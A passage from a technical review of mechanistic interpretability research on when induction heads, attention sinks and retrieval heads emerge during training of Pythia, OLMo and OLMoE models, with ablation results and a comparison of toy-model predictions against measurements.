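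The circuit's membership changed much more than its size. The overlap between the first and final circuits, measured as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 with thresholds from 30 to 100 instead of 50. In OLMo, the overlap was low because heads joined later. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads also dropped out. The ratios of OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end.

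The paper tested whether the heads that dropped out still mattered by removing them and measuring accuracy on a copying task. In Pythia, removing them when the circuit formed reduced accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training had no harmful effect. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that attend mainly to the first token whatever the text contains.

One of OLMoE's two strongest early heads began to attend to the previous copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy. Removing this head at the end of training still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, which is a large loss because the finished models got only about 4% to 5% of the answers right on this task. Another OLMoE head attended to earlier copies throughout training and never qualified as an induction head, yet removing it reduced accuracy by 3.2 points.

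These results fit the second version of the circuit that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, where one head finds the earlier copy and a later head uses its position. They also mean the usual attention test can miss heads that contribute to copying. Of the three models, only OLMoE had heads of this kind that had dropped out, so it isn't clear how common they are.

The strongest induction heads can change during training. A researcher who picks them from a finished model and traces them backwards may therefore follow one that formed long after copying began, and date the onset too late. Aoyama and colleagues avoid this by using the strongest head at each checkpoint, even if it differs from the last.

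Small models may also lose much of their ability to do induction. Howe found that the best induction score in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time the model had trained on 67 billion tokens. Size could therefore affect how long induction heads last, even if it hardly affects when they form. One model is not enough to establish this, and a score based on attention could fall because the model changed how it copies.

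### Later transitions in attention

Attention changes abruptly at other points in training too, and it is easy to mistake these changes for the onset of induction. Attention sinks spread through the three models long after copying had appeared:

| Model | Induction circuit near its final size by | Half of all heads are attention sinks by |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
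| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | 419 billion tokens |

In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% after 117 billion training tokens to 70% after 264 billion. In Pythia and OLMoE, it rose gradually. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, on the grounds that both trained on the DCLM corpus. But AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) says this OLMo trained on a version of Dolma, so the training text could equally explain the difference. The evidence for a long delay between induction and sinks doesn't depend on that comparison.

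Retrieval heads, which copy a particular fact from far back in a long text, change even later. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) tracked them across 45 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. In each test, the model had to retrieve a random passphrase hidden in a long passage. A head counted as a retrieval head if, in more than a tenth of the tests, its strongest attention was on the passphrase when the model answered.

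The model had about 100 retrieval heads until roughly 2,014 billion tokens, and then the number quickly rose to between 300 and 449. This rise came after about a thousand times as many tokens as the Pythia models needed for induction. Bayram does not claim that these are induction heads, which respond to a repeated token. Retrieval heads have to find the passage that answers a question.

The number of retrieval heads depends heavily on the test. In other experiments on the finished model, Bayram counted only 81 to 95, far fewer than at the late checkpoints. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, and it comes from a single training run. The first checkpoint is at 84 billion tokens, well after copying had appeared in the smaller OLMo-2, so the late improvement in long-range recall is not evidence that induction heads form late.

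### Toy predictions compared with language models

Toy models predict the order of events better than their timing. The equations of Muşat and colleagues give a formation time of about $1.7N^2$ for $N$ item-label pairs. A context of 2,048 tokens holds about 1,024 pairs, so the predicted time is about 1.8 million units. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0005, that is about 3.6 billion updates. The small language models with this context length, a batch size of 16 and the same peak learning rate began to form induction heads after about 2,870 updates.

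An error of a factor of a million is no surprise, given how much the equations leave out. It does mean that any date for a language model has to come from measurements on language models. The other predictions fare better to different degrees:

| Prediction from toy models | Evidence from language models | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token attention becomes visible before induction attention | The public Pythia, OLMo-1 and OLMo-2 checkpoints show previous-token attention before strong copying | Yes |
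| The output weights grow first, then the matching weights, then those for previous-token attention | No direct measurements found | Untested |
| The width of the model does not affect the onset | Total parameter count has no significant effect between 50 million and 6.9 billion | Roughly, though width has not been varied alone |
| More repetition brings the onset forward | More repetition makes the rise steeper, with no significant change in the onset | Partly |
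| Induction heads need enough reliable repetition | None formed within a billion tokens when only 30% of passages had a repeated pair, but the boundary fitted to artificial text wrongly rules out ordinary web text | The direction holds, but not the numbers |
| Longer contexts delay the onset, counted in updates | The onset comes earlier up to 2,048 tokens, with a possible delay at 4,096 | No, at least up to 2,048 tokens |
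| The equations give the number of updates before the onset | The estimate is about a million times too high | No |
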